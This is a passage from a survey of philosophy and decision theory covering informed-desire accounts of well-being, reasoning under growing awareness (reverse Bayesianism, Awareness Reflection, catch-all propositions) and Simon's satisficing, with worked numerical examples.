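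In a later paper, Smith made the same point with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk over and shake hands. But if he walks over in his present state, he may well hit his opponent. A calm adviser who knew this would tell him to leave the court.

The advisory form works only if the adviser has the right kind of concern for the person she advises. Sobel suggested in 1994 that someone who had known every possible life might see her actual self as we would see ourselves after a terrible brain injury, and might wish her dead. Railton's wording partly addresses this problem. He asked what the informed self would want if that self were about to find himself in the actual person's condition. This gives the informed self a stake in how that life goes, but he could still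 despise it.

### Enoch's dilemma

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles a subjectivist to correct desires. Changing a watch's weak battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to show the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery could not make the reading wrong. Similarly, correcting desires so that they track what is good seems to assume that something other than desire makes it good. If desire itself makes things good, the correction looks arbitrary.

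Enoch argues that a theory based on corrected desires needs some rationale beyond its more believable results, because many theories could be built to give those results. Lewis pointed out that people already try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it is good. Enoch accepts this, but thinks it shows only that people take their desires to be evidence of independent values. He concedes that his argument does not refute philosophers who say that ordinary thought about value is partly confused and offer informed desire as a replacement. According to Sobel, Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams all meant their theories this way.

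Sobel replies by describing a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure that she is equally hungry each time, vary the order and hide the labels from everyone. Each precaution improves the test by helping to give her an accurate impression of how the flavours taste, even though nobody knows the right answer in advance and there is no fact about which flavour she ought to like. Sobel thinks full information does the same for larger choices. It tracks independent facts, as Enoch says it must, but these are non-evaluative facts about what an option would be like. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for the option as it really is.

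This reply answers the dilemma for factual information. It does much less to defend Smith's demand that desires be coherent, or Brandt's reliance on repetition, because neither simply gives the person a more accurate view of the facts. Enoch maintained his argument in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

On a simpler reading of the ice cream test, which Sobel credits to an anonymous referee, the taster already wanted a flavour she would enjoy and only learns from the test how to get it. Donald Hubin built a rival theory on this thought, in which only actual intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) count. On his view, the woman who marries her sweetheart and regrets it never had an intrinsic desire to marry him. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this theory, because Enoch thinks Hubin also owes an explanation of why some desires count and others do not. But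 anyone who does not share Enoch's view can still use it. Sobel's theory, unlike Hubin's, also counts wholly new desires that information would give someone, such as the concern a selfish man would feel for his neighbours if he truly understood their lives.

### Comparing whole lives

Sobel accepts that a way of idealising people loses its justification if it can't give them an accurate impression of their options. Several critics had already argued that no one could have such an impression of all the lives open to them.

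Velleman objects to Brandt's view because people can represent the same facts in many ways, which may affect them differently. The professor could study a table of salaries and commuting times, or watch a film of himself sitting in traffic. Both could be accurate but might leave him with different preferences. Brandt asked for the most vivid representation, but the film may be more vivid only because traffic is easy to film. Sobel's forecast gives a better rule, which is to choose the representation that best matches the experience of living in Los Angeles. This rule can't settle how to represent things the professor will never experience, such as the effect of his departure on a rival department or what becomes of his research after he dies.

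Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the hope that a person could survey all her possible lives from a "birds-eye point of view". Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the difficulty by contrasting a choice between lives with a choice between ice creams. Eating liquorice ice cream today doesn't change a person's tastes, so she can compare it with peach. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that she might have no character of her own left on which to base a preference.

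Sobel examined ways a single evaluator might learn what many lives are like. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect her experience of the later ones. Once she remembers a hundred kisses, for example, she cannot find out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never been kissed. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she avoids this problem but has a separate verdict from each life. The verdicts still have to be combined, and the person combining them is unlike any of those who gave them.

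Loeb adds that learning enough would take many lifetimes, and that the laws of human psychology may rule out a person who could hold all that information in mind. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, replies that these are not strict laws, because physics allows for minds quite unlike ours. This answers the charge of impossibility, but it makes the adviser less like the person she advises, and the theory needs some resemblance between them for the adviser's wishes to reveal what is good for that person.

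Defenders have several replies to the argument about many lives. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that imagining an ideal adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. Gwern's survey describes a few more replies. Gerald Beaulieu argued in a 1997 thesis that an adviser with a good enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. Anton Tupa (2006) argued that she could judge a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view. Stephen Campbell (2006) proposed that she compare lives two at a time and use a points system to deal with ties and cycles. He accepted that the result would be imprecise, but noted that people's comparisons of ice cream are too.

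Tupa's proposal avoids the problem of shifting character, but it gives up much of what made full information attractive. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can read that it is sweet and sharp and still not know whether he wants it. Beaulieu's proposal is more promising, since people remember earlier stages of their lives and judge them with some fairness. But a woman who was religious in her youth and is secular in middle age remembers her youth as a secular person, and she can't tell from memory how her present life would look to her younger self.

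Gwern suggests a more radical answer, letting the ideal evaluator make mistakes. The objections require it to judge every life correctly, a standard hardly any moral theory could meet. This answer works for someone who wants a wise adviser. A subjectivist who says that the evaluator's preferences make a life good can't adopt it so easily, because the evaluator then has nothing to be mistaken about. She can instead allow preferences under full information to be incomplete. One commenter on Gwern's summary proposes that if some of a person's informed selves would choose one life and some the other, neither life is better for that person.

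### The order of reflection

The evaluator may also end up with different preferences depending on what she learns first. Suppose a young man could spend a year in the army and a year in a monastery. He may find the monastery pointless if he goes to the army first, but the army may disgust him if he starts in the monastery. Either order gives him the same two years of experience. Full information therefore does not determine which set of preferences is his, and the number of possible orders rises to 3,628,800 with ten such experiences.

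One response is to hope that the order stops mattering once reflection has gone on for long enough. That may happen with some questions, such as whether to spend one's life in constant pain, but nothing in the idea of full information guarantees it. Another is to count only what every order would lead to:

A is better than B for a person if and only if she would prefer A to B at the end of every acceptable order of reflection.

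If her preferences at the end of each order are transitive, this ranking is transitive too. But it leaves a pair of options unranked if any two orders disagree about them. A majority rule would fill many of these gaps but could produce cycles. For example, three orders of reflection could end with the following rankings of three careers.

| Order of reflection | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
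| First | doctor | monk | soldier |
| Second | monk | soldier | doctor |
| Third | soldier | doctor | monk |

Two of the three informed selves rank doctor above monk, two rank monk above soldier, and two rank soldier above doctor. If the majority ranking determines the person's idealised preferences, those preferences would violate transitivity, even though each informed self's preferences satisfy it. The same could happen to a single evaluator who forgets each life before turning to the next and then counts up her verdicts.

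The unanimity rule also depends on what counts as "acceptable". Some books and drugs would turn almost anyone into a fanatic, and a theorist will want to exclude them. But that exclusion is hard to justify without already having a view about which changes of mind are improvements, which brings back Enoch's dilemma. Sobel could exclude whatever gives a person a false picture of her options, but a book might make her a fanatic without saying anything false.

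### Whether to listen to the adviser

Even if the ideal adviser has clear preferences, the person she advises may not share them. Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with something she cares about. Norlin reports Rosati's example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel, and that empathy will make her want the woman to be more tactful. But if the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of himself wants him to. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the underlying intuition that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to her own ends.

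Norlin calls it an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers want. Beaulieu replies that a person's motives already include ideals about what sort of person to be. If the tactless woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, she already has a motive to care what her more empathetic adviser wants. Sobel thinks the worry about alien desires is overblown. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and nobody feels threatened by learning that they would like a dish they have never tried.

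These replies work best when the adviser is much like the person. A visitor, for example, asks locals whose tastes he expects to share. But the adviser in a full-information account has taken in every life the person could lead, and may no longer have the tastes she started with. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Sobel's own warning that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

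One remedy is to idealise less. Rosati suggests counting the wishes a person would have under conditions that she accepts as authoritative when she is calm and aware of the available information. Norlin thinks Rosati might also accept an account in which full information means everything the person is capable of knowing, and Murphy allows that a more modest condition might escape both Rosati's objections and Sobel's. But an adviser who knows less will sometimes be wrong in the same ways that led philosophers to idealise in the first place. Murphy prefers a theory with no hypothetical desires.

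### What a limited agent can do with the ideal

Nobody can work out what they would want with full information. Sobel mentions this common complaint and uses it against Enoch, arguing that subjectivists would hardly have chosen an ideal whose answers are so hard to discover if they had designed it to confirm what they already believed. This is a fair point about their motives, but it does not help someone choosing between two jobs find out which one she would want if fully informed.

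Defenders can again reply that the theory is a standard that defines her good, not a procedure for finding it. Some comparisons are also easy to make without a perfect forecast. In the discussion of Gwern's summary, a commenter compares a day that Alice spends reading a good book with a day that Bob spends being attacked by angry baboons, and Alice's day is clearly better. Another participant answers that we can also see at a glance that some computer programs will stop, although no general method decides this for every program. Both are right. Easy cases show that the ideal can give some guidance, but people hardly need it in those cases.

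Learning a little more can lead someone away from the choice they would make with full information, so the natural advice in harder cases, such as to visit the office and talk to people who work there, can make the choice worse. Suppose the woman rates her present job at 50 and the new one at 45. She learns that she would like the new colleagues, raises her rating of the new job to 55, and takes it. If she had also learned about the commute, she would have lowered that rating to 40 and kept her present job. By the standard of her informed preferences, she would therefore have chosen better if she had not learned about the colleagues.

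She can't avoid this by deciding to learn everything relevant, because she doesn't know what she has missed or how long it would take to find out. Some facts also can't be learned until after the choice. People often say, for example, that nobody can know what it is like to be a parent before having a child. Full-information accounts assume away both limited awareness and limited reasoning, so they offer no rule for when a person should stop investigating and decide.

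Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agreed. Gwern notes that this is close to Brandt's and Railton's theories, and suggests that objections to them may apply to it too. A commenter points out that Yudkowsky would consult people's improved selves about which ethical theory to use, whereas Railton's theory uses an improved self to judge how well a single life is going. Yudkowsky's proposal could therefore still work despite an occasional error, because it does not need the AI's estimate of what people would want to define what is good.

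A faster machine would make it easier to work out what people would want with full information and unlimited reflection, but somebody would still have to choose how it extrapolates. If people choose the method using their present preferences, uncorrected preferences determine how all the others are corrected. They could leave the choice to their improved selves only if they already had a method for working out who those selves are.

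## Extending decision theory to possibilities the agent has not thought of

Full-information accounts imagine a person who knows everything relevant. Some decision theorists instead leave the agent's knowledge as it is and ask how she should choose when her decision table may have parts missing, and how her beliefs should change when she discovers one. The problem of missing parts already troubled Savage in 1954.

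### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who fully applies the first chooses now among all the policies she could follow for the rest of her life, considering every way the world might turn out. Savage thought nobody could do this even for a picnic or a game of chess. Someone who applies the second deals with one manageable problem at a time. Savage's compromise was to look before leaping inside a "small world", a simplified decision table in which each state groups together many states of the full "grand world". He had no rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

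In one of Savage's examples, Jones chooses between a sedan, a convertible and no car. The simplest table gives each option one certain outcome. Jones might value the convertible at 8 and the sedan at 7, because he pictures himself driving with the roof down. But the convertible is better only if he gets the long holiday in the sun that he is hoping for. A finer table lists the outcomes with and without the holiday separately. If the chance of the holiday is 0.3, and the convertible is worth 10 with it and 5 without it, the convertible's expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. The sedan is worth 7 either way, so it now ranks above the convertible.

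The coarse table would have ranked the cars correctly if Jones had entered 6.5 in it. An outcome in a small world is a gamble in the grand world, and its value should be the average value of the ways the gamble could turn out. But to calculate that average, Jones has to draw the finer table he was trying to avoid.

Savage saw that the probabilities could be wrong too, even for someone whose choices in the small world obey all his axioms. A woman who puts the chance of rain at one third may be indifferent between winning a taxi ride if it rains and winning one if it stays dry, because a ride is worth twice as much to her in the rain. If the table lists both prizes as "taxi ride", she will seem to think that rain is as likely as not.

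In *Rational Decisions* (2009), the economist Ken Binmore concluded that Savage's theory holds only in small worlds. In a small world, as he understands it, a person can work out in advance how she would respond to any evidence she might get, and adjust her beliefs until they are consistent. In a larger world, something may happen that she never allowed for, and she has no reason to stick to beliefs she formed without considering it. This seems right if the axioms describe a finished set of beliefs. But it means the theory does not apply to most of the decisions people want help with, since hardly any come with a complete list of states. Theorists of limited awareness study how much of the theory still holds when the list is incomplete.

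### Why one list of states cannot represent unawareness

An agent assigns no probability to a possibility missing from her table, which is different from assigning it a very low one. A woman who puts the chance of wind at 0.001 puts the chance of no wind at 0.999, whereas a woman who has never thought about wind has no opinion on either.

In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the standard model, which has a single set of states, cannot represent unawareness. In such a model, an event E is a set of states, such as all the states in which it is windy. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, ¬ means "not", and Ω is the set of all states. Their proof uses three assumptions about unawareness.

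- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E, so K(U(E)) is empty.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The usual model adds that the agent knows whatever is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. The contradiction then takes only a few steps. Take a state in which the woman is unaware of wind. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E), her own unawareness of wind. By plausibility, she therefore does not know that she does not know U(E). But by KU introspection she never knows U(E), so "she does not know U(E)" is true in every state. She is therefore ignorant of something true in every state, which the model rules out. In symbols:

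U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

So there is no state in which she is unaware of anything. Weakening the last assumption doesn't help much. If the agent merely knows whatever follows from the things she knows, an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing, because Ω follows from every event.

The result depends on treating the modeller's list of states as if the agent had it too. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had avoided this in 1987 by adding a separate list of the propositions that the agent is aware of. An agent who is unaware of wind can then fail to know even a trivial truth that mentions it. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper (2006) instead used several lists of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. In states whose vocabulary lacks wind, "it is windy" and "it is not windy" are neither true nor false. "She does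 not know that she is unaware of wind" is therefore true only in states whose vocabulary includes wind, and the proof fails because it needs the sentence to be true in every state.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, adapt this idea to a single agent making a choice. They build her possible states from the basic propositions she is aware of, so the list changes when she thinks of something new. They count her as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She can therefore be unaware of something because nobody has yet formed the concept, as with early industrialists and the greenhouse effect, or because she has forgotten it for the moment.

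### Two ways for awareness to grow

In Steele and Stefánsson's main example, a tenant is deciding whether to buy a flat or keep renting. At first she considers only whether her rent will go up. Then she realises that her landlord might sell the flat, in which case she could not rent it at any price. This is awareness growth by expansion, because the new possibility is inconsistent with all the old ones. Next she realises that interest rates might rise, which would affect her if she bought. This is growth by refinement, because it splits each possibility she already had in mind into finer ones.

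A theorist can turn every expansion into a refinement by including a catch-all proposition, "none of the above", from the start. The landlord's decision to sell is then part of the catch-all until the agent thinks of it. Abner Shimony introduced catch-alls in 1970 to represent scientific theories that nobody had yet formulated, and philosophers have argued since about what probability they could have. Wesley Salmon thought nobody could assess it reliably, because a catch-all covers every theory that nobody has thought of.

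Steele and Stefánsson object that nobody can grasp "all the other ways the world might be". They also point out that an agent who does not suspect she has missed anything has no catch-all column in her decision table, so a model that includes one does not show how she sees the decision. They do accept a more modest "subjective" catch-all, which stands for the possibilities an agent thinks she may have left out.

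### Reverse Bayesianism

When a new state appears, its probability has to come from the old ones. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the old states should give up probability in proportion to what they had. For any two mutually exclusive propositions A and B that the agent was already aware of and thought possible,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P gives her credences (her degrees of belief) before her awareness grows and P⁺ gives them afterwards. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states and the agent scales up the rest, which keeps their ratios the same. Karni and Vierø called their rule reverse Bayesianism because the agent scales the old states down. They derived it from conditions on preferences, chiefly that her preferences should stay the same as far as the old states are concerned.

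Suppose someone thinking of buying a flat expects house prices either to rise or to hold steady, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Buying is worth 10 to her if they rise and 0 if they hold steady, and renting is worth 5 whatever prices do. She then realises that prices could crash and gives this a credence of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old states, so under reverse Bayesianism her credences in them fall to 0.48 and 0.32.

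| | Prices rise | Prices hold steady | Prices crash | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.6 | 0.4 | not considered | | |
| Credence after | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 | | |
| Buy | 10 | 0 | −20 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Rent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Before she thought of a crash, buying won by 6 to 5. Now renting wins by 5 to 0.8.

Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio of her old credences at three to two, but it does not require her credence in a crash to be 0.2. If that credence is q, buying is worth 6(1 − q) − 20q = 6 − 26q, which is less than 5 when q is greater than 1/26, or about 4 per cent. Her choice therefore depends on the value of q, which the rule does not determine.

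### When a new possibility changes the old comparisons

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality either. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You become convinced the two of them are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems much less likely, relative to an innocent friendship, than it did before.

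Suppose your credence was 0.8 in an affair and 0.2 in an innocent friendship. You now give the party a credence of 0.5, and a party would mean that the friendship is innocent. If you divide the other 0.5 in the same ratio as before, an affair gets 0.4 and an innocent friendship without a party gets 0.1. Your total credence in an innocent friendship is now 0.6. The ratio of affair to friendship has changed from 4:1 to 2:3, and you do not seem to have made a mistake.

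Their other examples are similar. When Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists who had never considered such a theory changed their relative confidence in old hypotheses about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. In a case of refinement, you know that a cinema is showing a foreign film and wonder whether it is a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the difficulty of the language matters too. You expect the owner to choose a film with simple language, and you associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

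A defender could say that in these cases your awareness first grows, with all the old ratios intact, and then you learn something. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, because nothing prompts the learning. The defender has a better answer in the case of the party, because another person suggests it, and the suggestion may itself be evidence. But you could have thought of the party on your own, and the affair would still have become less likely.

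Steele and Stefánsson call a weaker rule Awareness Rigidity: credences conditional on the old possibilities should stay the same. It fits the surprise party example, where the odds of an affair are still four to one on the assumption that there is no party. They reject this rule too, partly because of an example from Anna Mahtani. A fair ten-pence coin is about to be tossed in front of you, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a credence of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. You might now give heads 0.5, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.1. Your credence in the lion, conditional on the old possibilities of heads and the lion, is now 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Awareness Rigidity requires it to stay at 0.5, even though the new possibility takes probability only from the lion.

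A restricted version of reverse Bayesianism remains. The ratio of an agent's credences in two old propositions stays the same if her credences in both are unchanged conditional on the old possibilities, and the new possibilities favour neither. For example, a tenant who realises that her landlord might sell has no reason to change her mind about whether the new neighbours will be noisy or quiet. Steele and Stefánsson accept that this restricted version is no real constraint, because its conditions logically guarantee the result. It identifies the cases in which the simple rule is safe, but the agent has to judge for herself whether she is in one.

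It might not apply to the flat buyer. Thinking about a crash might convince her that local prices are volatile, so that she lowers her probability for steady prices to 0.2 and leaves her probability for a rise at 0.6. Buying would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 2, still well below 5. In her case, the dispute about ratios matters less than the probability and cost of a crash.

### Expecting to be surprised

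Sometimes people have good reason to think they have missed something. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on anything like the necessary scale, and even people who study it say its side effects are mostly unknown. A policy-maker might think it better than doing nothing under every contingency she can name and still decide against it. Her decision makes sense if she adds a subjective catch-all, a contingency that stands for whatever she has not thought of, and expects the proposal to turn out badly enough under it.

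For example, she may give the contingencies she can name a total credence of 0.9, and think that spraying would be 4 units better than doing nothing under each of them. Together they favour spraying by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units. The catch-all has the other 0.1, so it outweighs them if she expects spraying to be more than 36 units worse in the cases she can't name. If she refuses to spray, and her preferences are otherwise consistent, we can infer that she expects spraying to be at least 36 units worse in those cases.

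The inference shows what her choice commits her to but not whether she is right, and some value for the catch-all could make sense of almost any choice. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she can assess the catch-all partly from experience, since the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often disrupted nature and society. Someone else could point to unforeseen benefits. Their disagreement would then be about the historical record, which both can examine.

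In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their own model in a similar way. In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines. Each may succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has imagined, which they call x. So there are nine states, and the patient can fully describe only four of them. The model gives x a utility, which is higher for someone who finds the unknown exciting and lower for someone who fears it.

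Karni and Vierø measure attitudes through choices among bets, so it must be possible to settle every bet. No one could deliver x in a state where both medicines have familiar results, because there would be no new effect to deliver. But someone could promise to deliver whatever new effect turns up in a state where one does. Their model also lets a discovery change how much the agent thinks is still unknown. Mapping a new region of the Earth left less to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised many new questions.

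Even if a person can't tell what she will think of, she may have expectations about how it will affect her beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who is deciding whether to go to the beach. She considers sun and cloud, and suspects that there is some other kind of weather that she has forgotten. If she expects to be less confident of sun once she remembers it, she should be less confident now, because her later self will know everything that she knows and will have thought of more. They call this principle Awareness Reflection:

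P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A)

If an agent assumes that P⁺ will be her credences after her awareness grows, her present credence in A on that assumption should equal the credence P⁺ gives it. Her overall present credence in A should therefore equal the average of the credences in A she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

They defend Awareness Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Let F be the proposition that her credence in sun will be 0.4 once she has thought of the missing weather. Suppose her credence in F is 0.5 and her present credence in sun given F is 0.6. Awareness Reflection requires this second credence to be 0.4. A bookmaker sells her three bets at prices she thinks are fair.

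| Bet | Price | What it pays her |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 1 if it is sunny and F is true |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.60 if F is false |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.20 if F is true |

She has paid 0.70. If F is false, she gets back 0.60 and loses 0.10. If F is true, she gets 0.20 from the third bet. Her credence in sun is now 0.4, so she will accept 0.40 from the bookmaker for promising to pay him 1 if it is sunny. That promise cancels her possible winnings from the first bet, so she ends up with 0.60 and again loses 0.10.

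The argument works only if she can list the credences she might come to have and is sure that the only change will be that she becomes more aware. The first condition does not require her to know what she will think of. Awareness Reflection also allows her a lot of freedom. For example, if she now gives sun and cloud a credence of 0.4 each, she may expect to end up with either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with an even chance of each. Both credences average 0.4, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection while being certain that she will violate reverse Bayesianism.

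Steele and Stefánsson hold that preferences should follow the same pattern. Someone who now wants to go to the beach but expects to prefer staying at home once she is more aware would pay to commit herself in advance to going, and so would pay to act on less information.

### Credence in "none of the above"

Chloé de Canson (2024) thinks orthodox Bayesians can deal with possibilities an agent hasn't thought of without changing their theory. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, she examines the objection that a catch-all can't have a probability because nobody knows what it contains. In her example, someone about to unwrap a book has never heard of short stories and considers only that it might be a novel or a poetry collection. If he knows that the friend who gave it to him loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think it is probably neither. Likewise, a physicist who has read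 about the many theories that scientists have abandoned may reasonably expect current ones to be replaced by something nobody has yet formulated.

De Canson also argues that many ordinary propositions, not only catch-alls, are hard to assign a probability to. A person with no training in physics may have heard the names of two theories without understanding either, so they are as obscure to her as "some other theory". If this difficulty were a reason to leave propositions out, Bayesians would have to leave out much of what they study.

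A second paper by de Canson, *On Algebra Relativisation*, argues against the alternative, which is to list only the possibilities that the agent is aware of. With such a list, the laws of probability require her to be certain that one of those possibilities is true. A filmgoer who can think only of thrillers and comedies must therefore be certain that the film is one or the other, and should be willing to bet her life on it. But she may be unable to name another genre without believing that there isn't one. De Canson proposes that the list should cover whatever the agent takes to be possible, whether or not she is thinking about it, with a catch-all for anything that she can't specify.

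Steele and Stefánsson could reply that anyone asked to bet her life would immediately start to wonder about other genres, and would then have a subjective catch-all. But this supports de Canson's point that the person was never certain in the first place. De Canson's objection succeeds against any model meant to record what a person really believes. It is weaker against a model meant only to describe the decision table the person is currently using, because someone who has forgotten a possibility will choose as if it did not exist.

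To choose, an agent also needs utilities as well as credences. The flat buyer could have initially assigned a credence of 0.1 to "something else happens to prices", but she would still have had to decide how well buying would do in that case. Evidence that scientists often replace their theories makes it likely that the next theory will be a surprise, but it doesn't show whether the surprise will be welcome.

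### Decision trees that grow

Karni and Vierø, like de Canson, still place every surprise on a list fixed in advance. Hammond (2026) drops this assumption in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur. Hammond's "enlivened" trees can grow new branches that nobody could have described beforehand, and he argues that no single tree or list of states could contain them all.

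Hammond's agent repeats three steps. After each decision, she discards the branches of her decision tree that she can no longer reach. She then adds detail to what remains, using whatever she has since noticed and the time freed up by having a smaller tree. Finally, she makes the best choice in the enriched tree. Hammond is interested in the second step, and the other two are routine.

Somebody who considers new possibilities only when they arise could follow these steps without ever expecting her decision tree to grow. Hammond thinks she would move abruptly from one model to the next. For instance, a village that plans to deepen its well may compare the cost of drilling with the benefits of the extra water, and only later realise that it could be draining its neighbours' wells. It would do better to ask at the outset whether it needs a groundwater survey.

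Because nobody can follow every branch to its end, Hammond's agent cuts the tree short and gives each cut a numerical estimate of how good things will be from there on. She maximises the expected value of these estimates. Chess programs do something similar when they evaluate a position without working out every possible continuation. This makes the procedure usable, but the quality of the choice depends on the estimates. A chess program can check its estimates against millions of finished games played under fixed rules, but a village deepening its well has far less evidence, and its estimate has to cover events that would change the rules.

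### Experiences that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that estimates of this kind fail for some choices. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. A person who has never had such an experience can't know what it will be like, so she can't give it a value by imagining it. The experience may also change what she cares about most, so she doesn't know whether to go by her present preferences or her later ones. Paul suggested that she could choose based on whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

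Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can, to some extent, evaluate unfamiliar outcomes. For example, people decide whether to go to a film festival or stay at home, even though part of the attraction is the chance of finding a kind of film they have never heard of. Similarly, someone may decide to drive to work because "some unusual incident" might happen to a cyclist, without listing the possible incidents. In their view, an outcome that a person can't yet imagine is an extreme case of one that she describes vaguely. She can judge it from what she does know, and her curiosity is only one of the considerations.

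This reply deals fairly well with the first part of Paul's argument. A woman who has never had a child can ask parents how their lives changed, and can take account of the money, the lost sleep and her own record of coping with upheaval. But parenthood may already have changed the priorities of the parents she asks, which brings back the second part of the argument. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an experience can transform a person in this way, and they restrict Awareness Reflection to cases in which the person only becomes more aware, so it gives no guidance to someone who expects to care about different things afterwards.

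### The ends that the table takes as given

Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take an agent's ends as given. In their first example, a conservationist who wants only to get rid of weeds and pests is deciding whether to release a moth that eats prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She has not considered that the moth might eat native plants instead. Once she thinks of this possibility, she can add a column for it to her decision table and adjust her credences. (When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus and did not become a pest.)

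If a moth that eats native plants counts as a pest, she can use her existing aim to judge how bad the new outcome would be. But she may find that she cares about the native plants for their own sake, which she had never considered. She then needs a value for something that was not among her ends. The extended theory has a cell in the table for that value, but it does not explain how she should arrive at it. It also does not help a person who has overlooked one of her own objectives, or who revises her ends as she deliberates.

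## Counting the cost of thinking: satisficing and bounded optimality

Models of awareness growth add missing rows and columns to a decision table, but in most of them the agent still fills in the table without using any time or effort. Other theorists keep her goals as they are but take into account the time, memory and computing power that thinking uses. On their view, she should use the best way of deciding that these resources allow, even if it sometimes leads to a worse action than unlimited thought would.

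One defence of ideal agents compares them to introductory models in physics, which leave out friction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicists later add friction back, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Theorists who account for the time and effort that thinking takes are trying to make a similar correction to models of ideal agents.

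### Holding out for a good enough price

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the calculations the classical theory calls for. He proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and take the first satisfactory option they find. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer at or above it. Treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory can be reasonable because offers often come one at a time, so the seller has to answer a $16,000 offer before she knows whether she will get one for $25,000.

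The best price to hold out for depends on what offers she can expect. Suppose she gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each week of looking costs her 2. If she has an offer of r, the next one will beat it with probability (100 − r)/100, and will do so by (100 − r)/2 on average. Waiting one more week therefore gains her (100 − r)²/200 on average, before the cost. She should be indifferent between accepting r and waiting when this equals the cost:

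(100 − r)² / 200 = 2, so r = 80

| Lowest price she accepts | Average sale price | Average weeks | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 2 | 71 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 75 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 20 | 57.5 |

Holding out for 80 also leaves her with 80 on average. Simon proved more generally that the best acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect to get if she refuses that day's offers and sets her later prices optimally.

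To calculate that price, she needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. Simon thought that people usually lack this information and manage without it. His seller starts with a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts. If she starts at 95 and lowers her price by 5 after each refusal, she gets about 76 on average, only 4 less than the best possible result. If the offers actually range from 0 to 60, the same rule gets her about 26, much less than the 44.5 she could have got if she had known the range. But a seller who wrongly calculated a threshold of 80 would never sell.

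These numbers depend on the starting price and the size of each cut, and Simon said little about how to choose either. He suggested that a person's aspiration level (the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory) rises when she finds good options easily and falls when she doesn't, and he called this a vague principle. It explains why people eventually settle on something, but not how high they should aim at the start.

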